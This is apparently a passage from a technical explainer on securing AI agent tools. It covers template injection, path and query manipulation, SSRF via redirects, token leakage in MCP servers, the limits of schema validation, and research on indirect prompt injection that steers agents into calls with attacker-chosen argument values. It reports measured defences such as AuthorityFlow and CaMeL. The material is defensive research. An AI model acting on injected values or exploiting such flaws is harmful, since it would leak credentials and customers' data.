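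CVE's *PraisonAI has a Template Injection in Agent Tool Definitions* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in PraisonAI, a system for running teams of AI agents. Some of its tools passed file content through a template engine. If that content included a user's input, the engine executed any template expressions in that input instead of keeping them as text. The developers fixed this in version 4.5.115.

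CVE rates the severity of PraisonAI's flaw at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 3.5 for Bitwarden's, and rates its possible effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. PraisonAI's flaw let someone run expressions inside the program that handled the message, while Bitwarden's let someone add fields to a message.

JSON escaping doesn't prevent this. Braces have no special meaning inside a JSON string, so a serializer leaves a template expression unchanged. An operator who serializes the body correctly and then sends the result through a template engine fixes the escaping flaw but lets the engine evaluate expressions in the inserted values.

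The two also have separate entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a list of types of software flaw. *CWE-1336*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), covers input that a template engine could interpret as expressions. It links to 462 known flaws, including one in Giskard Agents, where a chat function treated the user's message as a template. The Bitwarden record falls under a broader category, for input that changes how a downstream program parses the data it receives. CIRCL links that category to 9,801 flaws.

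Software can also run a value as a template if it fills in the same text twice. The first pass inserts the value, and the second fills in any placeholders the value contains, as if the operator had written them. The web server Caddy had a flaw like this. CIRCL describes it as exposing files and environment variables, which are settings that often hold a program's passwords.

The first Python version of `open_ticket` has a mild form of the same problem. It fills in the order number first and the note last. If the order number contained the text of the `note` placeholder, the last line would replace that text with the note too. A template engine that runs once over a fixed template avoids this, and so does the version that builds an object.

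For an HTTP tool, the remedy is to keep values out of the template's source text and run the engine once. Some products can't fully apply this rule because they let users write templates. A webhooks plugin for the publishing system Craft CMS let users write templates without restricting what the templates could do. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-32261*, a user with access to the plugin could call arbitrary PHP functions. Version 3.2.0 fixed the flaw. Dependency-Track limits the danger by removing features from its template language, so its notification templates can't include other files, read from the file system or execute arbitrary code.

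## How arguments change a request's path, headers or destination

A request with a correctly serialized body can still go to the wrong place. HTTP tools also insert arguments into the path, query and headers, and some take the whole destination as an argument. In 2026, researchers found flaws of all these kinds in published MCP software, so the evidence for them is firmer than for body template flaws.

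### Each part has its own encoding

Slashes separate the segments of a path, and a question mark ends it. Ampersands separate the fields of a query, and a line break ends a header. JSON escaping leaves most of these characters unchanged, so an argument that contains them can still alter the request, just as it can alter a web form.

Suppose the shop adds a third tool, `find_orders`, which looks up a customer's open orders:

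```
GET /orders?customer={{customer}}&status=open
```

An employee asks about a business customer called Reed&Co. If the software pastes the name in unchanged, it sends this:

```
GET /orders?customer=Reed&Co&status=open
```

The order service treats the first ampersand as the end of the name. It searches for a customer called "Reed" and probably ignores the unknown field `Co`. Nobody sees an error, and the agent may tell the employee about a different customer's orders.

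Percent-encoding prevents this. It replaces a character with a percent sign and the character's code in hexadecimal, so the name becomes `Reed%26Co`. The service separates the fields before decoding the name. The software has to encode each value before inserting it. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, points out that once a gateway has built the wrong request, the HTTP client can't recover the intended boundaries.

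| Part of the request | What can change its meaning | What keeps a value in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Any change at all | The operator fixes the host |
| Path | Slashes, question marks, relative steps | Percent-encoding, then a check of the final path |
| Query | Ampersands, equals signs, plus signs | Percent-encoding of names and values |
| Headers | Line breaks, unexpected header names | Rejecting line breaks, accepting only declared names |
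| JSON body | Quotation marks, backslashes, control characters | Serialization |

As with JSON, a library can do the encoding. In Python, the path for `read_order` and the query for `find_orders` would be:

```python
from urllib.parse import quote, urlencode

path = "/orders/" + quote(order_id, safe="")
query = urlencode({"customer": customer, "status": "open"})
```

The empty `safe` setting matters because `quote` otherwise leaves slashes unescaped, a default meant for whole paths. Here it receives a single value, and a slash in that value should not start a new path segment.

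The host has no such function. A well-formed host name can be the wrong one, and encoding can't fix that.

### A valid token on an altered request

The software adds the operator's token however the arguments have changed the rest of the request. The order service checks whether that token is valid for the endpoint (an address on the service, such as `/orders`), but it can't check whether the operator meant the tool to reach that endpoint.

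Suppose the shop's token can also read staff records at `/staff`, but the agent has no tool for reading them. Only the fixed text at the start of the path stops `read_order` from requesting `/staff`. If an argument can change the path, the agent may be able to read anything the token can, including records the operator may think are restricted because no tool reads them.

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is an attack in which an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker couldn't send directly. The definition reproduced in Akaoma's *CVE-2026-16481 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) covers requests to the server itself, other services on its internal network, and outside parties. The request has the server's privileges, so it can get past controls that would stop the attacker. Because an HTTP tool exists to send requests on someone else's behalf, a request is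 forged when it exceeds the limits the operator set.

### Arguments that change the path

A path can contain relative steps, such as a segment of two dots, which means "go up one level" as it does in a file system. Software often resolves these steps into a plain path before sending the request, which is called normalization. Path traversal is the use of such steps in a value to leave the part of the service that the operator chose.

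FastMCP is a Python library for building MCP servers. It can turn a web service's endpoints into tools by reading an OpenAPI description, a standard file that lists the endpoints and their parameters. OSV's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026) explains that FastMCP pasted path arguments into the URL without encoding them, then resolved relative steps such as `../`. Someone who controlled a path argument could reach any endpoint on the service behind the server, and FastMCP attached the operator's authorization headers to the request.

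All versions before 3.2.0 have this flaw. The fix in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-338* (2026) percent-encodes each value with the same function and empty `safe` setting as the shop's code above.

Google's MCP Toolbox had a similar flaw even though it checked its URLs. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11720* (2026), its HTTP tool inserted the argument into the path, checked that the protocol, host and login details hadn't changed, and only then normalized the path. A request could therefore pass the check and still go to another endpoint on the same host with the operator's credentials.

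Version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw, which affected every earlier version. NewReleases' *github googleapis/mcp-toolbox v1.3.0* (2026) dates that release to 21 May, 39 days before the public record of the flaw. The release notes list the fix as one of several bug fixes, so an operator who waited for a security notice would have stayed exposed until then.

FastMCP's flaw is recorded under SSRF and MCP Toolbox's similar flaw is under path traversal, so an operator who searches a catalogue by category could find one and miss the other.

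The MCP Toolbox flaw shows why software should check the path in its final form. After normalization, the path for `read_order` should still begin with `/orders/` and have exactly one segment after that. The prefix needs its final slash because a check for `/orders` alone would also accept `/orders-archive`.

This check is still useful when the software encodes its values, because some servers decode an encoded slash before they choose an endpoint. The shop could also use schema validation to require that order numbers contain only digits. A digits-only rule wouldn't work for paths that contain file names or product codes, which may legitimately include slashes and dots.

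### Added query fields and headers

Agentgateway is an open-source gateway that can convert MCP tool calls into requests to services with an OpenAPI description. Its developers' advisory, republished as GCVE's *GHSA-V2X6-WWFW-R2RQ* (2026), reports that the conversion didn't sanitize the values it put into paths, queries and headers, so a call could add path or query parameters, or whole headers, that the operator had not intended. The flaw affected only operators who used this conversion, and version 0.12.0 fixed it.

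An added query field can override a limit the operator set. In `find_orders`, the operator wrote `status=open` so that the tool would return only current orders. If a value could add a second `status` field, the result would depend on which one the service used, and the agent might receive years of old orders. Extra headers can matter more, because some services use a header to decide which organization's data to return, and requests usually carry their credentials in one.

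Agentgateway's developers fixed the query and headers in different ways. According to Guan, version 0.12.0 percent-encodes path values, query names and query values. For headers, it accepts only those that the OpenAPI description declares, and it doesn't let an argument replace a protected header or one already present. Encoding wouldn't have been enough for headers, because an undeclared header can have an ordinary name and value.

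Guan reports that a researcher known as spacewander tested agentgateway, LiteLLM, Unla and Higress and found the same flaw in all four. Tool arguments could alter parts of the request beyond the values they were supposed to fill, even though the projects used different programming languages and HTTP software.

A faulty library therefore can't explain the whole pattern. In each project, the developers had to write their own code to turn separate, labelled arguments into the text of a URL or a set of headers. An operator who writes a small gateway for internal use has to do the same, and an outside researcher is less likely to test that code.

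Guan details the fix only for agentgateway. Operators of the other three should check their own version, which they can do without an attack by pointing `find_orders` at a test service that displays the requests it receives, then searching for Reed&Co. If the test service shows a field called `Co`, the gateway isn't encoding query values.

### Redirects

Even when an operator fixes the host in a template, a request can end up at a different server. The service may reply with a redirect, a response that gives the client another address to try. HTTP software commonly follows redirects automatically, so the tool may contact a server that appears nowhere in its configuration.

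In MCP Toolbox, the operator sets a base URL and, if the service needs one, an authorization header, as Google's documentation shows. MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) reports that Toolbox cleaned its inputs but followed redirects without restriction and didn't check the network address it was about to contact. A path argument could lead Toolbox to a page on the operator's chosen service that redirects elsewhere, and Toolbox would then send a request to an internal system or an outside server.

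The flaw affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. An operator who installed 1.3.0 to fix the path flaw was therefore still vulnerable to this one.

Internal systems are attractive targets because some accept requests from any caller on the same network without a token. Checking the host name doesn't fully protect them, since a harmless-looking name can point to an internal address. The software has to check the IP address it connects to.

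The simplest fix is to stop following redirects automatically. *fix(security): disable automatic redirects in http_request tool (#624)* made this change in another agent. The tool had checked the first address against a list of allowed domains and rejected private hosts, but it followed redirects without repeating either check. After the change, the tool returns the redirect to the caller, which has to follow it with a new request that goes through both checks.

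Refusing to follow redirects automatically can break services that use them for ordinary reasons, such as a renamed endpoint. An operator could allow redirects within the same host, but the path would be unprotected unless the software repeated the path check. If the software refuses all redirects, the model sees the new address and may decide to call it. Because that address comes from a tool's response, ordinary code should decide whether to allow the call.

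A redirect can also leak credentials. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53840* (2026) describes a flaw that made OpenClaw, an open-source agent, forward the operator's custom headers when an MCP server redirected it to a different site. An attacker who ran or had broken into an MCP server could use this to collect API keys. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.12. HTTP libraries often drop the standard `Authorization` header when a redirect leads to another host, but they have no way to identify a secret in a custom header.

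### Tools that accept an address

Some tools let the model supply the host directly. MCP Toolbox has one that retrieves health records in a standard format called FHIR. Long results come in pages, and each page includes a link to the next. Google's manual page *cloud-healthcare-fhir-fetch-page* describes the tool's argument as the full URL of the page to fetch. The model would usually take this URL from an earlier response.

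The tool didn't check that URL and attached an access token to every request, whatever the host (OSV, *CVE-2026-16481*, 2026). If the URL pointed to an attacker's server, that server received the token. Depending on the configuration, the token belonged to either the user or the service account, and the service account's token could give access to health records and other Google Cloud services. The flaw affects versions 0.19.1 to 1.4.0.

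An attacker who learns a token can send requests from anywhere, without the agent, until the token expires or the operator revokes it. With a path flaw, every malicious request goes through the operator's software, where the operator can log and block it.

The AWS server for HealthLake, Amazon's health-record service, had a similar flaw, also in how it handled pages of results. TinyFish's *read only was a house rule* points out that read-only mode didn't limit what an attacker could do with the leaked credentials. It only stopped the server's own tools from making changes, so an attacker could still use the credentials to write as well as read if the account had that permission.

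A safer tool for fetching pages would hide the address from the model. The software could store the link and give the model a short label such as "next page". If the service identifies each page by a code, the tool could accept only that code, URL-encode it and add it to a fixed URL.

Contentful, a system for managing website content, had a flaw in its MCP server. Two of the server's tools, for exporting and importing content, accepted a host and a proxy (a server that relays a program's traffic) as optional arguments. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026), the code merged the model's arguments into the settings for Contentful's own library. The library built its address from whatever host those settings contained and attached the server's access token to every request.

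SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53957* (2026) adds that only these two tools left the host unprotected, and that their schema presented the extra arguments to the model as valid inputs. Both tools are off by default, but an operator who doesn't need them can block them outright rather than rely on the default. The underlying mistake resembles serializing all of the model's arguments into a request body. Code that copied only the fields the task needed would not have changed the host.

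### Who can trigger these flaws

The published records give different accounts of how an attacker can reach these flaws, and some mention only a caller who controls the arguments. They also contain several severity scores, which use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS scores run from 0 to 10, and versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in current use. The publisher of a record usually scores it, and others, such as the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), may add their own score.

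| Flaw | Severity, and who assigned it | Route to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| FastMCP, path | 10.0 (GitHub) | A caller who controls a path argument |
| MCP Toolbox, path | 9.3 (Google) | A caller who supplies path arguments |
| Agentgateway, path, query and headers | 4.9 (GitHub), 6.5 (NVD) | The inputs of an MCP call |
| MCP Toolbox, redirects | 8.0 (Google) | A direct attacker or a malicious prompt that comes from data |
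| MCP Toolbox, health records | 8.4, later 6.0 (Google), 7.5 (NVD) | A direct call or page links in data |
| Contentful, host and proxy | 7.7 (listed by SecureLayer7) | A direct call or injected text in Contentful entries |

In its summary for Contentful, GitLab describes the host and proxy as model-controlled and refers to an attacker who can call the tools. SecureLayer7 and CraftedSignal both explicitly mention injected content.

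Injection may still be possible when a record mentions only a caller. If a customer's note gives a false order number and the model passes it to `read_order`, the customer has controlled a path argument without connecting to the MCP server. As with values in a body, this is less reliable than a direct call, and none of the records includes an estimate of how often it would work.

An attacker can exploit the health-record flaw without injecting an instruction. A model that takes the next link from a response and fetches it is using the tool as Google's manual describes. If someone has altered the link, a classifier that looks for instructions would miss it, just as it would have missed the doctor's false email address.

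The scores are a poor guide to how much each flaw matters to a particular operator. GitHub gave agentgateway 4.9 and FastMCP 10.0, although both let arguments change the path of a request that could carry the operator's credentials. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026) shows that the 10.0 is based on an easy attack by someone with no account and serious harm to the server and other systems. It also records that Red Hat rated the flaw "high" instead of "critical".

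For agentgateway, GitHub assumed limited harm from a difficult attack by someone with an account. CVELogic shows that the other score, 6.5, is based on an easy attack that needs no account. Tenable, a security company, lists the 6.5 and cites MITRE and NVD as its sources.

Google assessed two of the MCP Toolbox flaws as equally dangerous, but scored the path flaw 9.3 and the redirect flaw 8.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) shows that the 8.0 includes a reduction because nobody had reported an exploit. All the other ratings are identical, so the redirect flaw would otherwise also score 9.3.

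Google lowered its severity score for the health-record flaw because it rated the attack as harder and the harm to other systems as smaller. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) records the drop from 8.4 to 6.0. OSV's entry still listed 8.4 in August, so operators using different databases could have given the flaw different priorities.

CVSS also doesn't measure the chance that a model will copy an attacker's value into a call. FastMCP's score of 10.0 fits a server that anyone on the internet can call. At the shop, only employees can use the agent, so a customer would first have to influence the model. But if the shop's token can read every customer's records, one successful attack could be as damaging as a 10.0 rating indicates.

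There is little sign of real attacks. CVELogic lists a public exploit for the FastMCP flaw, but in April the forecasting system EPSS put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at 0.08%. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation of the redirect flaw when it was published in July, according to MITRE's record.

### Tying a credential to its destination

In the health-record and Contentful flaws, the software chose the token before the destination and attached the same token wherever the request was going. An operator can prevent this by storing each token with its intended protocol and host, and attaching it only if the finished request matches both. The software would block a request to any other host or send it without the token.

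The check belongs in the code that attaches the token, because every request has to pass through it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81101* (2026) describes a command-line tool that put the check elsewhere. Users could set the address of an MCP service in two ways. One accepted only the vendor's own hosts over HTTPS, but the other saved any address next to the user's access token without checking it. If an attacker persuaded a user to enter a false address, the tool sent the token there.

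This rule wouldn't have stopped the path flaws in FastMCP or MCP Toolbox, because those requests went to the right host. The remedy for those flaws is a narrower token. If the shop's token for `read_order` can read only orders, a request to `/staff` fails even when the path check misses it. Some services offer only one token with access to everything, so the shop depends entirely on its own software to build the path correctly.

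A request to the wrong host can also do harm without the token, because an internal system that requires no credentials would still answer it. The operator therefore has to restrict the host as well. As a second barrier, OpenCVE suggests a firewall outside the tool's software that lets the machine contact only approved addresses. The firewall would work even if the tool had another, undiscovered flaw. But it can't restrict which paths the tool requests on an approved host, and it won't stop the agent from sending data to an approved service.

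## What schema validation catches and what it misses

An operator can also check the model's arguments before the software builds a request from them. The usual method is schema validation, in which ordinary code compares the arguments with a description of the allowed fields, types and values, and rejects anything that doesn't match. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive a customer's note is. But a schema mostly describes the form of a value, so it can accept a harmful value that has the right form.

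### A schema for the ticket tool

JSON Schema is a standard language for these descriptions, and its schemas are themselves JSON. One for `open_ticket` could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$"},
    "priority": {"type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3]},
    "note": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 500}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "priority", "note"],
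  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The order number and the note must be text, and the priority must be a whole number. `enum` lists the permitted priorities, so 99 fails. `maxLength` limits the note to 500 characters. `pattern` requires the order number to be exactly four digits, with `^` and `$` marking the start and end of the text. Without them, any text containing four digits in a row would pass. If `read_order` used that looser rule, an order number could contain slashes and change the request's path.

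The `required` list makes all three fields compulsory, so the model can't omit the priority and leave a gap in the body template. The last line disallows undeclared fields, which JSON Schema otherwise permits. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) explains that a schema specifying only the object type accepts an object with any fields. Disallowing undeclared fields wouldn't have protected Contentful's users, because Contentful's schema declared the host as a valid argument.

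A schema can also include descriptions, which the model reads but a validator ignores. If the operator describes `order_id` as "a four-digit order number" but leaves out the pattern, the validator accepts any text. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 popular MCP servers. For 77% of the tools, the argument descriptions included limits on how to use the tool, such as input requirements.

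One server in the study, Markdownify, has a tool that converts web pages to text. The tool's schema declared the address as a string and described it as the URL of a page, and the server's code checked only that it wasn't empty. An address on the server's internal network passed both checks, so the tool was vulnerable to server-side request forgery.

Some designs use a model to enforce the rules in the descriptions. *Gecko* (2026) describes a simulator for agents' tool calls that first applies fixed rules like those in the ticket schema. It can then use a language model to compare the call with the descriptions. Shi and colleagues' defence, SpellSmith, adds security guidance to the descriptions and has the model review its calls. In their tests, it reduced the attack success rate to 0.13% on 792 malicious prompts. These methods can cover rules that are hard to write in JSON Schema, but they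 again depend on a model's judgement.

### Three calls

Suppose the employee asks for a ticket about the cracked lamp in order 4417, and the model might make any of these calls:

| Call | `order_id` | `priority` | `note` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | `"4417"` | `2` | `"Lamp shade cracked."` | Accepted |
| Wrong type | `"4417"` | `"high"` | `"Lamp shade cracked."` | Rejected |
| Wrong order | `"4471"` | `2` | `"Lamp shade cracked."` | Accepted |

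The validator rejects "high" as an order number because it is text. It accepts 4471, another customer's order number, because it has four digits. The model may have swapped two digits, or a customer's note may have given it the wrong number. A stricter pattern wouldn't help, because the validator has to accept every real order number.

Other rules depend on facts outside the call, but code can still check them. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, a proposal to change MCP (fredericbarthelet, 2025), gives the example of a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates. JSON Schema can check that a date has the right format, but the server has to compare it with today's date. The shop's wrong order is harder to catch because the right answer depends on the employee's request, which the ticket service never receives.

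The proposal, now final, changes what happens after a call is rejected. Previously, the application often didn't show the model the error, and some agents repeated the same invalid call. The coding tool Cursor, for example, typically sent the same past date three times. Under the current rules, a server returns the error as a tool result, so the model can correct the value and try again. This helps with ordinary mistakes, but a model following an injected instruction can also use the error to make its call acceptable.

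### Four places to check

The software can check a call's arguments, the assembled request and the response, and the receiving service can apply its own rules. Each check has different information available:

| What is checked | What it can catch at the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | A priority of "high" | A real but wrong order number |
| Assembled request | An extra field in the body, or a path outside `/orders/` | A wrong order number in a well-formed request |
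| Receiving service's own rules | An order that doesn't exist or that the caller may not use | A wrong order that the caller may use |
| Response | A missing field or a delivery date of the wrong type | An instruction in the customer's note |

Tool arguments need both validation and serialization. The note `Said "yes".` passes the schema but breaks the request body if it is inserted without escaping. The operator could write a pattern that forbids quotation marks, but then employees couldn't record a customer's exact words or a measurement in inches. Validation is still necessary because serialization alone would let through an invalid priority such as 99.

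The software can parse the assembled request body and confirm that it has exactly three fields, with the same values as the arguments. It should also reject repeated field names, because the checker and the ticket service may use different values for the same field. With correct serialization, this check should always pass, so a failure would reveal a fault in the template.

The receiving service can check requests against its own records and permissions. The MCP specification covers a related case, in which a server gives the model an identifier, such as one for a shopping basket, to use in later calls. It calls the identifier "a name, not a capability" and advises servers that know who is calling to check the caller's permission every time. Similarly, knowing an order number shouldn't be enough to open a ticket for that order.

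The ticket service can make that check only if the request identifies the employee. If every request carries the shop's shared token, they all appear to come from the same caller. Higress can instead pass on the credential the client sent, so the service could apply that employee's permissions. This would stop an employee's agent from opening tickets for a region the employee doesn't handle, but it wouldn't stop the call for order 4471 if the employee is allowed to handle both orders.

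### Checking one input but not the result

A flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox shows what can happen when software checks one argument but not the request it builds. The Toolbox includes a tool that forecasts from data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The model supplies the source of the historical data and the names of the columns to use. An operator can restrict the tool to a list of allowed datasets.

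According to OSV's *SQL Injection and Security Boundary Bypass in googleapis/mcp-toolbox* (2026), the tool checked only the data source against the list of allowed datasets. It then inserted the column names into an SQL query without escaping them and ran the query without checking it again. Someone who controlled a column name could therefore change the query and read tables outside those datasets.

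The tool accepted the column names as plain text, so they would have passed a type check. Escaping them would have kept them from changing the rest of the query. Checking the finished query against the list would have added a second safeguard, because the query, not the data source argument, determines which tables BigQuery reads.

The flaw affects versions 0.13.0 to 1.3.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-15829* (2026) lists its severity as 8.6 out of 10, based on the attack being easy for someone who already has some access.

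A check on the finished query has to work in unusual cases too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14538* (2026) describes a flaw in another MCP Toolbox tool, which runs SQL queries directly. It did check the whole query by asking BigQuery to analyse it without running it. For some kinds of query, however, BigQuery returned an empty list, and the tool treated this as permission to continue. Security engineers call this failing open. The tool should have failed closed, refusing any query it couldn't assess.

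This flaw affects versions 0.16.1 to 1.4.0, so upgrading from 1.3.0 to 1.4.0 fixed the flaw in the forecasting tool but not this one. An operator can reduce the harm from both flaws by giving the Toolbox an account that can read only the allowed datasets, because BigQuery applies its own permissions to every query it receives.

### What MCP requires and what software enforces

The 28 July 2026 version of the MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. A server that declares an output schema must also return structured results that match it. The specification recommends, but does not require, that clients check these results before passing them to the model.

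Each MCP server supplies its own schemas, so schemas can also come from strangers. A schema may refer to another schema at a network address. If a validator fetched that address automatically, whoever wrote the schema could choose where the validator sent a request. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids automatic fetching. It also recommends rejecting a schema that can't be validated because an outside part is missing, and limiting schema complexity, since a very complex schema can overload the validator.

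Badly formed schemas seem to be rare. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers from the official registry, limited to those that run locally and come from one package service. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, and none of the tools' schemas had a serious error. But a valid schema can permit almost anything, and it has no effect unless software enforces it.

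Shi and colleagues found that all 1,856 tools in their study had an input schema. They also collected 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers, and 81% of these let untrusted input reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query or a network request. The two collections cover different sets of servers, so these figures don't measure how well schemas prevent such flaws, but they do show that a schema is a poor sign that a server handles its inputs safely.

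Even the official MCP software development kits (SDKs) don't enforce every rule in the specification. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules in the November 2025 version with the Python and TypeScript SDKs and confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript one. For example, the Python SDK accepted 1001 for a value that should be between 0 and 1. In another case, an SDK filled in a default for a missing required field, so later code couldn't detect the omission.

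The project's own test suite didn't find any of these gaps. Both SDKs passed all 42 checks that applied to them, mainly because the suite sends valid messages. Sun and colleagues also sent malformed web addresses when opening connections to 32 public servers, and all 32 servers accepted them. But when a request for data contained a malformed identifier, 15 of the 21 servers that supported such requests rejected it, five looked for the data and reported that it didn't exist, and one accepted the request.

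These gaps concern MCP's own messages, not the arguments of an operator's tool, so they don't show that a server would accept a priority of "high". But a rule can be in a schema without the shop's software enforcing it. To check, the shop can send the call with the wrong type to a test copy of the ticket service and see whether the call gets through.

Higress validates a tool's arguments when the client uses the July 2026 protocol. If it can't use a tool's argument definitions for validation, it fails closed by rejecting every call to the tool, though the tool may still appear in the list. An operator can mark such a tool as available only to clients that use older versions of the protocol. Higress's manual doesn't mention validation for those clients, so the shop should test with both kinds of client.

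The definitions are also less detailed than the ticket schema. The manual's settings for an argument include its type, whether it is required and a list of permitted values, but no pattern or length limit. The shop's ticket service would therefore have to check the form of the order number and the length of the note. Arguments are text unless the operator specifies otherwise, so forgetting to declare the type of `priority` would let the model send any text.

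Higress never checks a tool's output against its output schema. It includes the schema in the tool lists it sends to older clients, which could check the results themselves, but omits it from the lists for the July 2026 protocol. Clients on that protocol therefore get argument validation but no output schema.

Few servers return structured results that an output schema could check. Only 234 of the 1,856 tools in Shi and colleagues' study had an output schema. *Structured Content vs Content*, a June 2026 survey of the code of 22 popular servers, found that only three sent structured results. Another declared output schemas in its code but removed them before clients could see them. The rest sent only text, which clients could sometimes parse as JSON.

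An output schema, where one exists, protects some fields better than others. If `read_order` returned a delivery status that could only be "sent", "delivered" or "returned", no customer could put an instruction there. The customer's note has to allow ordinary sentences, so an instruction written that way would pass validation. If the schema doesn't declare the note and disallows undeclared fields, validation would reject the whole response, whereas a response template would drop the note and keep the rest.

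### When a policy sees only part of the request

A gateway can also inspect a request's body before forwarding it. An operator might write a policy that blocks any ticket whose body contains a certain field. Reading a very large body uses a lot of memory and delays the request, so gateways often limit how much they read.

Guan found that when a body exceeded this limit, agentgateway gave the policy only the first part, with no sign that anything was missing, but still sent the whole body to the service. A policy could therefore approve a request whose first part contained nothing forbidden, and the service could then act on forbidden content in the rest.

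In version 1.4.0, a policy can read `request.body` only if the whole body fits within the limit. Otherwise, a rule that uses it fails with an error. A separate value, `request.bodyPrefix`, contains the first part of a large body, for rules that need only the beginning, such as one that identifies a file's type.

The change doesn't make every rule safe, because a "deny" rule that fails with an error doesn't block the request. A deny rule meant to stop tickets with a forbidden field would still let an oversized ticket through. Agentgateway's documentation recommends writing such a policy as an "allow" or "require" rule, which blocks the request when the gateway can't evaluate the rule. This also blocks legitimate requests with large bodies, so the operator may need to raise the limit.

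Limits on argument length make this less likely to matter. A ticket with a four-digit order number, a one-digit priority and a 500-character note produces a body that should fit within any reasonable size limit. The operator of a tool that uploads documents would have to choose between setting a high limit and rejecting large files.

### Valid arguments chosen by an attacker

An attacker can get the wrong order number into a ticket without defeating any of these checks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. An attacker adds a false "correction" to the transaction data, and the agent pays the right person an amount that is wrong but still a valid number.

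*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks work, using a benchmark of 144 cases built on AgentDojo. In each case, the agent handles the same user request twice, once with normal data and once with data that an attacker has changed. The attacker can write in places such as emails, reviews and transaction notes, but can't alter the user's request, the tools or protected records. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out a call containing the attacker's chosen value.

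Without a defence, 93.1% of the attacks succeeded on Qwen3.6-27B and 57.6% on GPT-4o. Defences against injected instructions were less effective on these attacks than on ordinary injection because the attack may contain no instruction to detect, as with the doctor's false email address.

Wang and colleagues designed a defence called AuthorityFlow, which checks where each value came from. For the shop, it would work like this:

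1. A model reads the employee's request and the tools' descriptions, and decides which sources may determine which facts. For example, the employee's request may determine the order number, but the customer's note may not. These decisions stay fixed from then on.
2. When the agent proposes a call, AuthorityFlow traces each important argument back to the text that supports it, including any facts in between.
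3. It checks whether that text supports the value and whether its source may determine it. It blocks the call if either check fails.

Let $f$ be a fact that an argument depends on, and $E$ the text that supports it. $S(E, f)$ is 1 if the text does support the fact, and $A(E, f)$ is 1 if every source of that text may determine the fact. Otherwise, each is 0. AuthorityFlow accepts the fact if

$$V(f) = S(E, f) \land A(E, f) = 1$$

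where $\land$ means "and". If the customer's note claims that the order number is 4471, the text supports the value, so $S = 1$. But the note has no authority over the order number, so $A = 0$ and the call fails. If the model swapped two digits by mistake, no text would support 4471, and $S$ would be 0.

A source's authority depends on the task. If the employee asks for the customer's delivery instructions in the ticket, the customer's note may determine the ticket's text but still not the order number. When Wang and colleagues instead gave each source a fixed level of trust, the agent completed 59.7% of harmless tasks, down from 82.6%, and the attack success rate changed little. When they removed the check on sources, the attack success rate rose from 9.0% to 62.5%.

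The table compares AuthorityFlow with three other defences. DRIFT checks that the agent's calls follow an expected plan and that their arguments stay within limits. CaMeL enforces data-flow rules outside the model.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3.6-27B | Harmless tasks completed, Qwen3.6-27B | Attack success, GPT-4o | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% | 57.6% | 81.9% |
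| Spotlighting | 69.4% | 92.4% | 59.7% | 84.7% |
| DRIFT | 39.6% | 86.1% | 37.5% | 79.9% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% | 5.6% | 73.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.7% | 43.8% | 2.1% | 39.6% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but the agent completed only about half as many harmless tasks as it did without a defence. AuthorityFlow kept most of the agent's usefulness and let through 13 of the 144 attacks on Qwen3.6-27B. An operator might accept that rate for support tickets but not for bank transfers.

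Blocking a call protects the user but may leave the task unfinished. With AuthorityFlow alone, an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's original task in 27.1% of attacked cases. Adding a step that proposed a replacement value for AuthorityFlow to check raised this to 58.3%, and the number of successful attacks did not increase.

AuthorityFlow's checks rely on a language model, so the choice of model matters. With Llama-3.3-70B as the checker instead of Qwen3.6-27B, 24.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 62.5% of harmless tasks. Wang and colleagues don't report any adaptive attacks, which might succeed more than 9.0% of the time. They leave a more robust checker to future work.

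The shop may have a simpler way to protect the order number. If the employee starts the agent from an order's page, the application already knows the number and can fill in `order_id` itself. The shop can then remove that argument from the schema so the model can't open a ticket for another order, though the model would still write the ticket's text.

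## How well-formed requests leak data, and how data-flow rules limit it

A ticket can have the right order number, valid JSON and an approved destination, and still show one customer's address to another. Checks on a request's form can't prevent this, because whether the ticket leaks data depends on what the text contains and who will read it.

### Another customer's details

Suppose the ticket service emails the customer a copy of each new ticket. An employee asks the agent about order 4471, so that customer's name and address enter the agent's context. In the same conversation, the employee asks for a ticket about the cracked lamp in order 4417. The model writes the note from everything in its context, and mixes up the two orders:

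```
{"order_id": "4417", "priority": 2, "note": "Lamp shade cracked. Send replacement to B. Customer, 34 Sample Road."}
```

The ticket satisfies the schema and goes to the right endpoint, but the lamp's buyer receives a stranger's name and address.

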